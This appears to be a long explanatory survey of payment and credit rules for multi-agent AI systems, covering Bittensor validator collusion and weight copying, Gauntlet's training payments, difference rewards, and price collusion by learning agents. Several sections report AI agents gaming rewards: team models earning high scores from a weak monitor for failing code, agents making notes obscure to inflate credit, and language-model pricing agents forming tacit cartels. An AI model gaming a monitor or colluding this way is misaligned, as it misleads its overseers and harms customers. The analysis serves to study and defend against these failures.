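A coalition may be able to increase its share of the stake even if it starts with a minority. In Bittensor's own simulations, 64 validators graded 448 miners while a coalition with 40% of the stake gave high weights to its own members. To keep its 60% share, the honest side had to do at least 60% of the useful work if honest validators agreed perfectly. It had to do at least 67% if their weights typically varied by 20% of the average, and 73% if they varied by 40%.

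Bittensor says variation on its subnets is usually between 20% and 40%, and acknowledges a "40% stake + 30% utility attack". In this attack, a coalition that starts with 40% of the stake and does 30% of the useful work can earn more than 40% of the new tokens, stake them, and eventually reach a majority.

Under this formula, honest disagreement helps the coalition. With 40% of the stake, the coalition needs only another 10%, which is a sixth of the honest stake, to reach the threshold. Its own miners therefore get the highest consensus weight that validators with a sixth of the honest stake will support. If the coalition gives honest miners nothing, their consensus weights drop to the highest level that validators with five-sixths of the honest stake support. When all honest validators give a miner the same weight, these two levels are equal and the coalition can't move that miner's consensus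 weight.

Bittensor calls its results consensus guarantees, but they come from random simulations of a single tempo and an argument that the result extends to later tempos. The simulated validators also had fairly similar stakes within each side, unlike the validators that Lui and Sun found on the live network. Raising the threshold, say to 60%, would not help, because an honest side with less than that share of the stake would have no protection, even if it did all the useful work.

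### Earning by copying

Validators can also profit without favouring any miner. The weights are public, so a validator can skip the testing and copy what others reported. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes a refined version, in which the copier submits the stake-weighted median weight for each miner. It reports that many large copiers used this method and earned more per token staked than any single honest validator.

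For example, suppose four validators with equal stakes grade two miners. Three test the miners and give the first one 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, and the rest to the second. The fourth skips testing and copies the consensus weight of 0.5 for each miner. The rule clips a tenth of the weight assigned by each of the two validators that disagreed with the consensus, and nothing from the copier. The copier gets 26.3% of the validators' pay, and those two get 23.7% each. The validator that tested the miners and gave 0.5 also gets 26.3%, but it has to pay for testing.

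Bittensor validators earn by predicting the consensus, which is another form of the problem with paying for agreement. If most validators copy others' grades, only a few honest ones actually grade the miners, and bad miners last longer.

The defence against copying is to hide the weights until they are out of date. In Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* scheme, a validator puts its encrypted weights on the blockchain. After a set number of tempos, a public network called Drand releases the key, and the weights become visible and count towards the payouts. Until then, copiers can see only older weights.

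Suppose the true weights in the example have moved to 0.7 and 0.3, and all three honest validators report them. If a copier still submits 0.5 and 0.5, its weight on the second miner is clipped to 0.3, and its bond with the first is too small. If it always lagged this far behind, it would get 21.1% of the validators' pay, while the honest validators would get 26.3% each. But if the miners' relative quality hasn't changed, the old weights are still correct and copying pays as well as before.

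In earlier versions, validators had to reveal their weights themselves, so they could wait to see the others' weights and then withhold their own if revealing them would lower their income. The automatic release of the key closed this loophole. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates an earlier encrypted version to December 2024.

The scheme remains off by default, and owners who turn it on choose the delay. A long delay makes copied weights less accurate but also postpones new miners' grades. Bittensor gives new miners a period of immunity from removal and warns owners to make it longer than the delay, because otherwise a miner could be removed before its first grades count.

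Bittensor's guides claim that the scheme makes copying impossible, but they also say that nothing can prevent it when rankings barely change. They suggest tasks that require miners to keep improving. They report no figures on how much copying there was before or after the change, so the argument for the defence relies mainly on the payment formula. Encryption also can't stop validators from sharing their weights privately before submitting them. A group could pay for one set of tests and share the results, and every member's weights would be up to date.

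### Who holds the stake, and what earns rewards

Lui and Sun, who work at the decentralised-AI company FLock.io, analysed daily records of 121,567 accounts on 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts together held a majority of the stake.

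Most accounts belong to miners, whose pay doesn't depend on their own stake, so these percentages exaggerate how few validators matter. But stake was also very unequal among validators, with the top 1% holding 65% on average. The sum of validators' squared shares of stake, another measure of concentration, had a median of 0.06. About 17 validators with equal stakes would produce the same value, and nine of them would hold a majority.

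These figures show how few parties would have to collude, but they aren't evidence that anyone did. Some of the stake belongs to people who lend it to validators. They could withdraw it if they noticed cheating, but they might have little reason to if the cheating raised their own income.

Lui and Sun then compared rewards with stake and with what they call performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together exactly, and 0 means no linear relationship:

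| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

They conclude that stake largely determines rewards and that quality has little effect. The link with stake is part of the design for validators, but it is more puzzling for miners, because a miner's own stake does not appear in the formula for its pay. Successful miners may keep more of their earnings as stake, in which case higher rewards would lead to higher stake, not the other way round.

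The performance measure is also a poor guide to quality. Lui and Sun measure miners' performance by trust, which Bittensor defines as the fraction of a miner's weighted grades that remains after clipping. If every validator gives a useless miner 0.001, no clipping takes place and the miner has perfect trust. A weak correlation between trust and reward therefore doesn't show that good work goes unrewarded. Researchers would have to test the miners' work independently to find out whether it does.

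For the same reason, basing more of the miners' pay on trust, as Lui and Sun propose, could reward agreement without rewarding quality. Their other main proposal is to ignore any stake above the level of the 88th-percentile account. In their data, this raised the share of accounts needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Large holders could respond by splitting their stake among several accounts, but the estimate assumes that they don't.

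All these data predate the February 2025 change in how the network divides tokens among subnets. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration and left the study of its effects to later work.

### Paying for training by the change in loss

Some subnets can give validators a better basis for their weights than personal judgement. Gauntlet, a scheme for training one language model on many people's computers, measures how much each contribution improves the model's predictions. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues introduced Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) and ran it on Bittensor.

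In each round, every participant, or peer, trains a copy of the shared model on some text and uploads a compressed description of the changes it proposes. A validator tries out a small step in the proposed direction and measures the loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. For an update Δ to a model θ, the score on a batch of text D is

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

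where L is the loss and β sets the size of the step. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the peer scores 0.004. A harmful update gets a negative score.

The score estimates a peer's marginal contribution by comparing the model with and without that peer's update, but neither version includes the other peers' updates. Two peers that submit the same useful update can therefore both score well, although the second copy adds little.

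Raw scores vary a lot between rounds, and the validator had time to test only five peers per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested peers against one another and keeps a running rating for each, like a chess rating. In a small simulation, a peer that processed twice as much text as another soon had a higher rating, and a peer using a model three steps out of date fell behind in the ratings.

### Copied and idle work

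Peers publish their updates, so an idle peer could copy another peer's and upload it before the round closes. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own text. The validator records +1 if the peer's update improves the model more on that text than on a random sample, and −1 otherwise. An honest peer should build up a positive average. A copier never trained on its assigned text, so its average should stay near zero. Gauntlet multiplies this average by the peer's rating to get the peer's final score.

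The check records which improvement is larger but not by how much. A peer might therefore copy most of an update, add a little training on its assigned text, and pass often enough to earn a good score. Lidin and colleagues do not report such a case, and random variation in the loss would make a very small amount of training hard to detect.

Checks that take less compute cover more of the peers. A peer loses a quarter of its running average each time it uploads late, uses the wrong format or has a model more than about three steps away from the validator's. Five failures in a row would cut the average to 24% of its starting value.

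The validator then turns the final scores into shares of the payout by subtracting the lowest score from every peer's score and squaring the results. Squaring should discourage people from splitting their computers among several accounts. For example, if the lowest score is zero, an account with ten processors that scores 10 earns ten times as much as ten single-processor accounts that score 1 each, combined. But the advantage depends on how quickly scores fall with less computing power. Two accounts would earn more than one if each scored above about 71% of the single account's score.

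Subtracting the lowest score opens a loophole in the published formula. Suppose an honest peer scores 10 and a copier scores 0. If 0 is the lowest score, the copier earns nothing. But if another peer scores −10, the adjusted scores become 20 and 10, and after squaring, the copier earns a quarter as much as the honest peer. Someone with two accounts could therefore copy with one and deliberately score badly with the other. This follows from the formula, but Lidin and colleagues do not discuss it.

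Only the 15 highest-scoring peers' updates went into the model. Gauntlet scaled them to equal size so no peer could dominate by submitting a very large update. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful behaviour could still go undetected, or do damage before a peer's score fell. For example, an update could improve average predictions while teaching the model to respond badly to a rare phrase. The validator with the most stake alone supplied the list of 15 peers, so Yuma Consensus protected the payouts but not the choice of updates.

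### What the training runs achieved

The 2025 run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, with no control over who took part. It performed about as well as a model that the same team trained conventionally for the same number of steps:

| Test | Gauntlet run | Conventional training |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 71.4% | 71.9% |
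| ARC-Easy (school science) | 59.2% | 58.9% |

The peers may have used more text to reach this result. The conventional run processed 120 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while estimates for the open run range from 100 to 200 billion. The open run's loss fell faster during the first half. Lidin and colleagues suggest that the payments encouraged peers to process more text or adjust their settings for a quick improvement. The payment rule rewards both, but while more text serves the objective, a setting that lowers the loss today could make the finished model worse.

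*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different accounts contributed. Anyone could join, but the developers expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama on HellaSwag, scoring 80.6% to Llama's 84.3%. Open participation therefore produced a model comparable to a conventional one of similar size, but the conventional model was almost three years old by then.

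On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. It could have used up to 20, so it probably rejected some for poor quality or failed checks, as well as for lack of room. Lidin and colleagues do not report how many peers tried to copy, how many succeeded, or how much money those peers received. They also did not train a comparable model without Gauntlet's checks. The run shows that useful training can survive whatever cheating took place, but not how much cheating the checks prevented.

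### Who controls the payment rule

Soon after the large run, its developers left the network. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI founder Sam Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). TAO's price fell by 15% before partly recovering. Dare and Steeves had co-authored the 2025 paper on Gauntlet.

Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets, taken away its moderation rights and pressured it by selling tokens. Steeves denied that he could suspend a subnet's payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations.

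If Dare was right, one person could override the payouts even if the validators graded honestly. Clipping only governs how a subnet's tokens are shared among its members, so it can't prevent someone from cutting off those tokens altogether.

The departure also showed the risk miners had taken by investing in equipment for subnets whose owner could leave. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, carried a report that miners were organising to restart three subnets from their public code. Steeves proposed a rule called Locked Stake, which would tie ownership of a subnet more closely to tokens that the owner can't quickly sell.

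Another proposed change, called Gamma, would let subnets spend some of their new tokens on computing, storage and other services from other subnets, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). These payments would be internal transfers, like those in the auction economies. A party that controlled both the buyer and the seller could overpay itself to make the seller look busier than it was. That would be profitable if the apparent demand persuaded token holders to put more stake behind the seller, which would then receive a larger share of the new tokens.

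## Paying each agent for the difference it makes

In most of the schemes so far, agents affect one another's income through bids, gifts or grades. A designer can prevent this by calculating every payment from the team's score. Each agent earns the team's score minus what the team would have scored without that agent's action. Gauntlet's loss-based payments follow the same principle. Agents B and C in the first ledger could no longer inflate a payment between them, because neither would pay the other.

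### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, apply this idea to computer networks, building on work they had begun publishing by 1999. Write G for the team score, a for everyone's actions, a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ for a default action, such as doing nothing. Agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

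Suppose the team scores 70 and would have scored 60 if the agent had done nothing, so the agent earns the difference, 10. If it switches to an action that raises the team's score to 75, it earns 15, because the 60 depends only on what the others do. So while the others' actions stay the same, anything that raises the agent's pay raises the team's score by the same amount.

Paying every agent the full team score also passes this test, but it makes learning harder. Suppose each of 100 agents adds or subtracts one point at random. An agent's own choice then accounts for only 1% of the variance in the team score. The difference reward removes the other 99 agents' contributions. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives this as the reason difference rewards work better in large groups.

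Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the problem with a road network. Six drivers split equally between two routes, and each trip costs 83. After a shortcut opens between the routes, drivers who minimise their own costs end up two to a path across the three possible paths, and every trip costs 92. By their cost formulas, a driver who gives up the shortcut raises its own cost from 92 to 93 but cuts the total for all six from 552 to 524, so a driver who cares only about its own trip won't switch. With a difference reward based on the total cost, switching would raise that driver's reward by 28.

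In simulated data networks, sending traffic by the lowest-cost path led to costs per packet up to 32% higher than using agents trained on rewards of this kind, even though the lowest-cost-path method had exact, up-to-date costs and the agents had only estimates.

The choice of default doesn't affect which action pays best, but it does affect how much the agent earns. If the default would ruin the job and leave a score of 0, the same agent earns 70 instead of 10. This is harmless when training compares an agent's actions only with its other possible actions. It matters if training copies the highest-paid agents, because an agent with a disastrous default will look more useful than one with a harmless default.

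### Estimating what would have happened

A difference reward needs the score of something that didn't happen. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, wanted to train teams in the video game StarCraft, which they could not rewind and replay. Their method, COMA, trains a neural network called a critic to predict the team's future reward, Q, from the state of the game and everyone's actions. It then compares an agent's chosen action with the average over the actions that agent might have taken:

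Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)).

Here s is the state, and πᵢ(a′ᵢ) is the probability that agent i takes action a′ᵢ. If the critic predicts 80 for attacking and 60 for retreating, and the agent does each half the time, the average is 70. Subtracting this average gives 10 for attacking and −10 for retreating, without anyone having to choose a default action.

Foerster and colleagues tested four kinds of battle, with 35 training runs for each method. The table gives average win rates:

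| Team | Independent learners (%) | Shared critic without the comparison (%) | COMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The independent figures are for the better of two versions. The counterfactual comparison added 4 to 10 points, but the shared critic added more in three of the four battles. The critic also creates a new risk, because an agent can earn credit for actions that the critic wrongly predicts will help.

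### Replaying a team of language models

Teams of language models are often easier to replay than a video game, because their work consists mostly of text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this to measure the effect of a single message:

1. The team works on a problem, and the system records everything its agents read and write.
2. The system returns to one message and asks the same agent for several alternatives.
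3. The rest of the team finishes the job from each alternative, usually more than once.
4. Each alternative earns its average final score minus the average for the others.

If one message leads to a correct answer in three of four continuations and the only alternative does so in one of four, the first earns 0.5 and the second earns −0.5.

With four continuations per message, this method ranked alternatives much as a separate set of 16 continuations did, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 means identical order). The correlation between two sets of 16 was 0.73, while a critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29.

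Chen and colleagues then trained a two-agent team on mathematics. It solved 82.8% of problems on the MATH500 test, compared with 74.5% when both agents received the same score for the whole attempt and 69.3% with a critic. These runs limited outputs to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the average gain over the untrained model was only 2.26 points, compared with 1.17 for the critic. Chen and colleagues trained only one model per method.

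The measurements become less useful in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for the opening message into two halves and compared how each half ranked the alternatives. The rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in a two-agent chain but only 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The first message in the longer chain hardly affected the outcome, so there was little to measure. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the computation required also rises with the length of the record and the number of messages.

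Another method, which takes less computation, is to remove an agent altogether. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of agents in which a "Thinker" works out an approach and a "Solver" writes the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone, so the Thinker gets no credit if the Solver would have scored as well without it.

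With one training algorithm, this raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points over a shared reward for all four models tested. Other tests gave mixed results. On a set of competition problems, one model rose from 20% to 35%, while another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different algorithm, a third model scored 84.4% on MATH500, against 87.0% with a shared reward. The method also used extra calls to the checker, so these comparisons do not hold the amount of computation equal.

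Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the message it wrote. The credit for every message the agent might have written shifts by the same amount, so the messages' ranking doesn't change. But the amount differs between agents, which would distort a procedure that compares agents' earnings.

### Making oneself indispensable

An agent that acts more than once may be able to raise its pay by making its team less able to finish without it. Suppose A writes notes early in a task and finishes the job later, and the team scores 100 whether or not the notes are clear. If they are clear, another agent could finish in A's place and score 80, so A's final action earns 100 − 80 = 20. If only A can understand them, the team would score 0 without that action, so A earns 100.

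The alignment argument doesn't cover this case, because A's earlier action changed the score that the rule later subtracts. If training adjusts each message using only that message's credit, the later payment doesn't reinforce the obscure notes. But if agents accumulate payments and the training procedure copies the richest ones, it will favour A. Removing A from the whole task, instead of only from its last turn, would close the loophole. Both the exploit and the remedy are derived from the formula.

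Agents may also be able to leave files or other changes outside the record. Chen and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't apply when such hidden information affects the continuation, so a designer must record this information and restore it before each replay.

### Why the payments don't add up

Difference rewards can cost far more than the work is worth, or pay nothing for it. Suppose a finished job scores 100 and an unfinished one scores 0:

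| | Team score | A earns | B earns | Payer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job requires both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Either could do it alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either could do it, but B stands aside | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the first row, removing either agent destroys all the value, so each earns the full 100. In the second, removing either one changes nothing, so each earns nothing. But if B stands aside, A earns 100 and can share it with B.

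Standing aside can hurt the team even when one worker is enough to do the task. Suppose each agent succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the other. Together they succeed 99% of the time, so the average score is 99 and each earns 99 − 90 = 9. If B stands aside, the score drops to 90, but A earns 90, so the pair's income rises from 18 to 90. B wouldn't do this alone, since it would lose its 9. It would if A compensated it, if one party owned both accounts, or if training rewarded their combined income.

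An owner can also profit by splitting a job between two accounts. One agent that does all the work earns 100, but if two accounts each do an essential half, each earns 100 and the owner collects 200. This example and the numbers above follow from the payment rule, not from an experiment.

Paying out 200 costs a laboratory nothing if the payments are only training signals, but in a market with real money, someone has to supply the extra 100. The payer could deduct 50 from each agent whatever happens, so that each gains 50 if the team succeeds and loses 50 if it fails. The incentives stay the same, but the agents need savings to cover their failures, and the payments add up to the score only when the team succeeds.

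Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this conflict is general. If pay depends only on what a team produces, and the team divides exactly that amount among its members, no division gives all of them a reason to put in the efficient amount of effort. For example, if two partners share everything equally, neither will spend 6 on effort that produces 10, because each would get back only 5. Both would weigh the full benefit of their own effort only if each received the whole 10.

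Member i receives a share sᵢ′ of each extra unit of output. Full incentives require every sᵢ′ to equal 1. But if the team pays out exactly what it produces, the shares must add up to 1, so they cannot all equal 1 when there are two or more members. In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, then gives a proof that does not assume smoothness.

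An outsider can solve the problem by keeping money the team forfeits. In the contract Baik describes, members divide the output if it reaches the efficient level and get nothing otherwise. Suppose two members must each spend 30 on effort to produce 100. If output reaches 100, they get 50 each. If one slacks and output falls to 60, both get nothing and the outsider keeps the 60. A member who slacks saves 30 but loses 50, so both work.

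However, the outsider now profits when the team fails, so it could pay one member 25 to slack. That member would end up with 25 instead of 50 − 30 = 20, and the outsider would keep 35. These figures are again calculated from the rule. A laboratory that gains nothing from forfeited training rewards has no such motive.

### Copies and the Shapley value

The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's earnings, always pays out exactly the score. It pays each agent its marginal contribution, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled. If a job worth 100 requires both A and B, whoever arrives second adds 100, so each averages 50. If either could do it alone, whoever arrives first adds 100, and each again averages 50. Holmstrom's theorem implies that paying out exactly the score weakens incentives. When the job requires both agents, for example, each receives only 50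 for making a difference of 100.

The Shapley value also rewards copying. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, consider two sellers, A and B, who have identical data for training a prediction model and each receive half the payment. If A sells the same data again under another name, the payment is split equally three ways and A collects two thirds. With nine extra copies, A would collect ten elevenths.

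Their remedy multiplies each seller's Shapley value by

e^(−λ × total similarity to the other sellers' data),

where similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the rules to a payment of 100, with λ = 1. It also includes the Banzhaf value, which averages an agent's contribution over all possible groups of the others and gives each group equal weight. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) lists the Banzhaf value among the rules that resist copying.

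| | A earns | B earns | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Shapley value, A sells twice | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Shapley value with penalty | 18.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 |
| With penalty, A sells twice | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Banzhaf value | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Banzhaf value, A sells twice | 50 | 25 | 75 |

Copying no longer raises A's income under the penalty or the Banzhaf value, but it still lowers B's. Under the penalty, A loses half its income and B loses three-quarters, so A goes from earning the same as B to earning twice as much. A procedure that compared the owners' wealth would still favour A. These figures are calculated from the rules. Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee only for A's own income.

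They also prove that if the market can't identify sellers, no rule can both divide the full payment and guarantee that copying never pays. Even the honest pair therefore loses money under their penalty. The penalty also depends on recognising copies, so a seller could avoid part of it by making its data look different while keeping the useful information. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes the approach as heuristic.

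### Exact credit for the wrong thing

None of these rules checks whether the score is right. Suppose a judge scores a wrong answer 40 on its own and 90 with a confident explanation. The agent that wrote the explanation earns 90 − 40 = 50, although the answer is still wrong. Chen and colleagues say their method is exact only "for the terminal reward it is given", and all their tasks had answers a program could check.

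In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a solo student project for a Stanford course in 2026, Park tested what happens when a weak judge supplies the score. Teams of three 8-billion-parameter Llama models wrote short programs. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the monitor, read their discussion and code and gave a reward between 0 and 1. The monitor never saw the tests that showed whether the code worked.

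Park compared three ways to turn the monitor's judgement into pay. Agents received the full team score, separate grades from the monitor, or the change in the monitor's score when the system resampled their contribution. The table gives results on 50 new problems, averaged over five training runs:

| Payment | Programs that worked | Monitor's reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
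| Shared score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Separate grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Counterfactual credit nearly eliminated the overpayment, possibly because the monitor gave praise for teamwork and presentation that a resampled contribution would often have earned too. The subtraction would then cancel that praise. An agent that found unusually persuasive wording would still profit from it.

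The agents may also have learned less under this rule. As Park describes the method, each agent's credit multiplies its training update, and a difference between two scores is usually smaller than a full score. Smaller updates would give the agents less opportunity to learn how to score well with the monitor. The team did learn something, since its pass rate on the training problems rose by 13 points, but the table has no untrained team for comparison. The multiplication could also reinforce bad behaviour, because if an agent lowered a score that was already below average, the two negative numbers would multiply to give a positive one.

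The standard errors are about 0.05 for the counterfactual gap and 0.07 for the shared-score gap, so the difference between them is probably not due to chance. The 0.10 lead over the shared score in working programs is less certain, because its combined standard error is about 0.07. Results from one pair of model sizes and one type of task are not enough to establish a general defence.

The monitor's mistakes mostly favoured programs that failed. These programs received 0.61 on average, compared with 0.73 for those that worked. Of the 1,000 programs in the evaluation, 40.5% failed but still received at least 0.5, while only 1.3% worked and received less. About half of all the programs failed, so roughly four in five failures received at least 0.5.

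### Protecting the score

Replaying the task more often averages out random errors, but it won't correct a biased judge. A judge that overpays failing code will overpay it in every run. Giving Park's monitor the test results would have helped more.

The designer might not need to test everything. In one case the monitor gave 0.9 to a malformed program. Suppose agents learned to get 0.9 for every failure, while working programs still earned 0.73. If the designer tests a fraction q of programs and pays those 1 for passing and 0 for failing, working code earns more when

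0.73(1 − q) + q > 0.9(1 − q),

which requires q above about 15%. This assumes that agents can't tell which programs the designer will test, and that working code takes no extra effort.

Tests can also miss mistakes. One program in Park's evaluation counted how often a piece of text appeared in a longer one but missed overlapping matches. It would have passed any set of tests without an overlapping example. An agent that could read the tests might learn to pass only those, so the designer should hide the tests and add new ones when failures turn up.

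Li and colleagues tried a different safeguard, which lets agents grade themselves and each other but limits the effect of those grades. An outside checker first gives both agents 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. The agents' grades can then move the reward by at most 0.2, so each agent receives at most −0.8 for a wrong answer, however much they praise each other. An agent that claims more credit for a correct answer also takes more blame for a wrong one.

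Peer grades gave results close to those from a shared reward. One model scored 87.0% on MATH500 under both rules. With peer grades, it did slightly better on one of the other tests and slightly worse on another. The limit prevents the agents' grades from overriding the checker, but a wrong answer that the checker accepts still earns both agents at least 0.8.

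## Price collusion and false identities among learning agents

The bidders that Kolumbus and colleagues studied colluded because their users had set up payments between them. Sellers can also keep prices high without exchanging money or messages if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut, which economists call tacit collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls it "autonomous algorithmic collusion" when learning programs reach such prices without being designed to. Most of the evidence comes from simulated shops, but agents that bid against one another for a turn are in a similar position.

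### How simple learners kept prices up

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two programs each sell one product, which costs 1 to make, and set their prices at the same time each round. A lower price attracts more customers but not all of them, because some prefer the other product. If each program maximised only its profit in the current round, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

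The programs use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with one number, Q, for every combination of last round's two prices and its own next price. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates the entry it used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

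Here α sets the speed of learning, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. With δ, a program can learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to a worse situation next round. The programs start by choosing prices at random and experiment less over time. They have no information about demand and can't communicate.

Calvano's team measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the programs captured, from 0% at the competitive result to 100% at the monopoly result. The share ranged from 70% to 90% across learning settings and was 85% in the main experiment of 1,000 sessions. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

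High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program that has learned badly may overcharge by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained program to cut its price for one round and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its long-run profit.

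Programs priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory, and so couldn't punish a price cut, or when they gave little weight to future profits, and so weren't deterred by punishment. With the discount factor δ at 0.35, the share of extra profit fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12%. This is good evidence that retaliation supported the high prices in the main experiment.

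### Training time and design

At a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take eight years at one price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues argue that the programs still matter, because prices start to rise much earlier and firms could train the programs in simulation before using them.

Simulation helps less than expected because each pair of programs develops its own pattern of prices and punishments. When the researchers matched trained programs with new partners, the share of extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

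Other objections concern the artificial market, where demand never changes and each program sees its rival's exact price. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, reports that Q-learners can also collude when they can't reliably detect cheating, again if they have enough time to learn. Low prices then set off temporary price wars, even when weak demand caused the low prices.

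Collusion weakened more when a firm entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The programs then captured less than 60% of the extra profit, and many price cuts became profitable. Economy of Minds trained on at most 100 problems and replaced agents throughout, so such slow learners would have little chance to form a stable cartel there.

### Language models need far fewer rounds

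A language model doesn't have to learn about price wars from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, describe demand or reveal that the competitor was a program.

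The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts. In the first, they repeatedly told the agent not to undermine profitability. In the second, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts, but they were higher under the first, where total profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the first prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from emphasis and not from missing information.

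Fish and colleagues then looked for a reason in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they rewound sessions to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Such notes can therefore raise prices, but fewer than 0.3% of the original sentences mentioned price wars, so they may explain only part of the original result.

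The 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings also hold with GPT-5.2, with noisy or unequal demand, and between different kinds of pricing agent. The researchers also found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, where colluding bidders keep their bids low. In a bucket brigade, low bids would cut the previous agent's income, as a bidding ring does.

Language models can also collude by dividing up a market. Agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) ended up doing this when they chose how much of several products to sell. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) reports that frontier models formed "de-facto price cartels" in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs in which models run competing businesses.

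Their own simulation often produced the opposite. Five language-model firms sold an identical product for a year of simulated days, and each customer bought from the cheapest of three randomly chosen firms. Firms that ran out of cash left for good. Without special instructions, the three models behaved very differently:

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price ÷ unit cost |
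|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until most had failed, and the survivors then raised prices. The Sonnet firms found a price that kept all five in business. Karten and colleagues did not test whether the threat of retaliation held that price up, so it isn't clear whether the Sonnet firms were colluding or just covering their costs.

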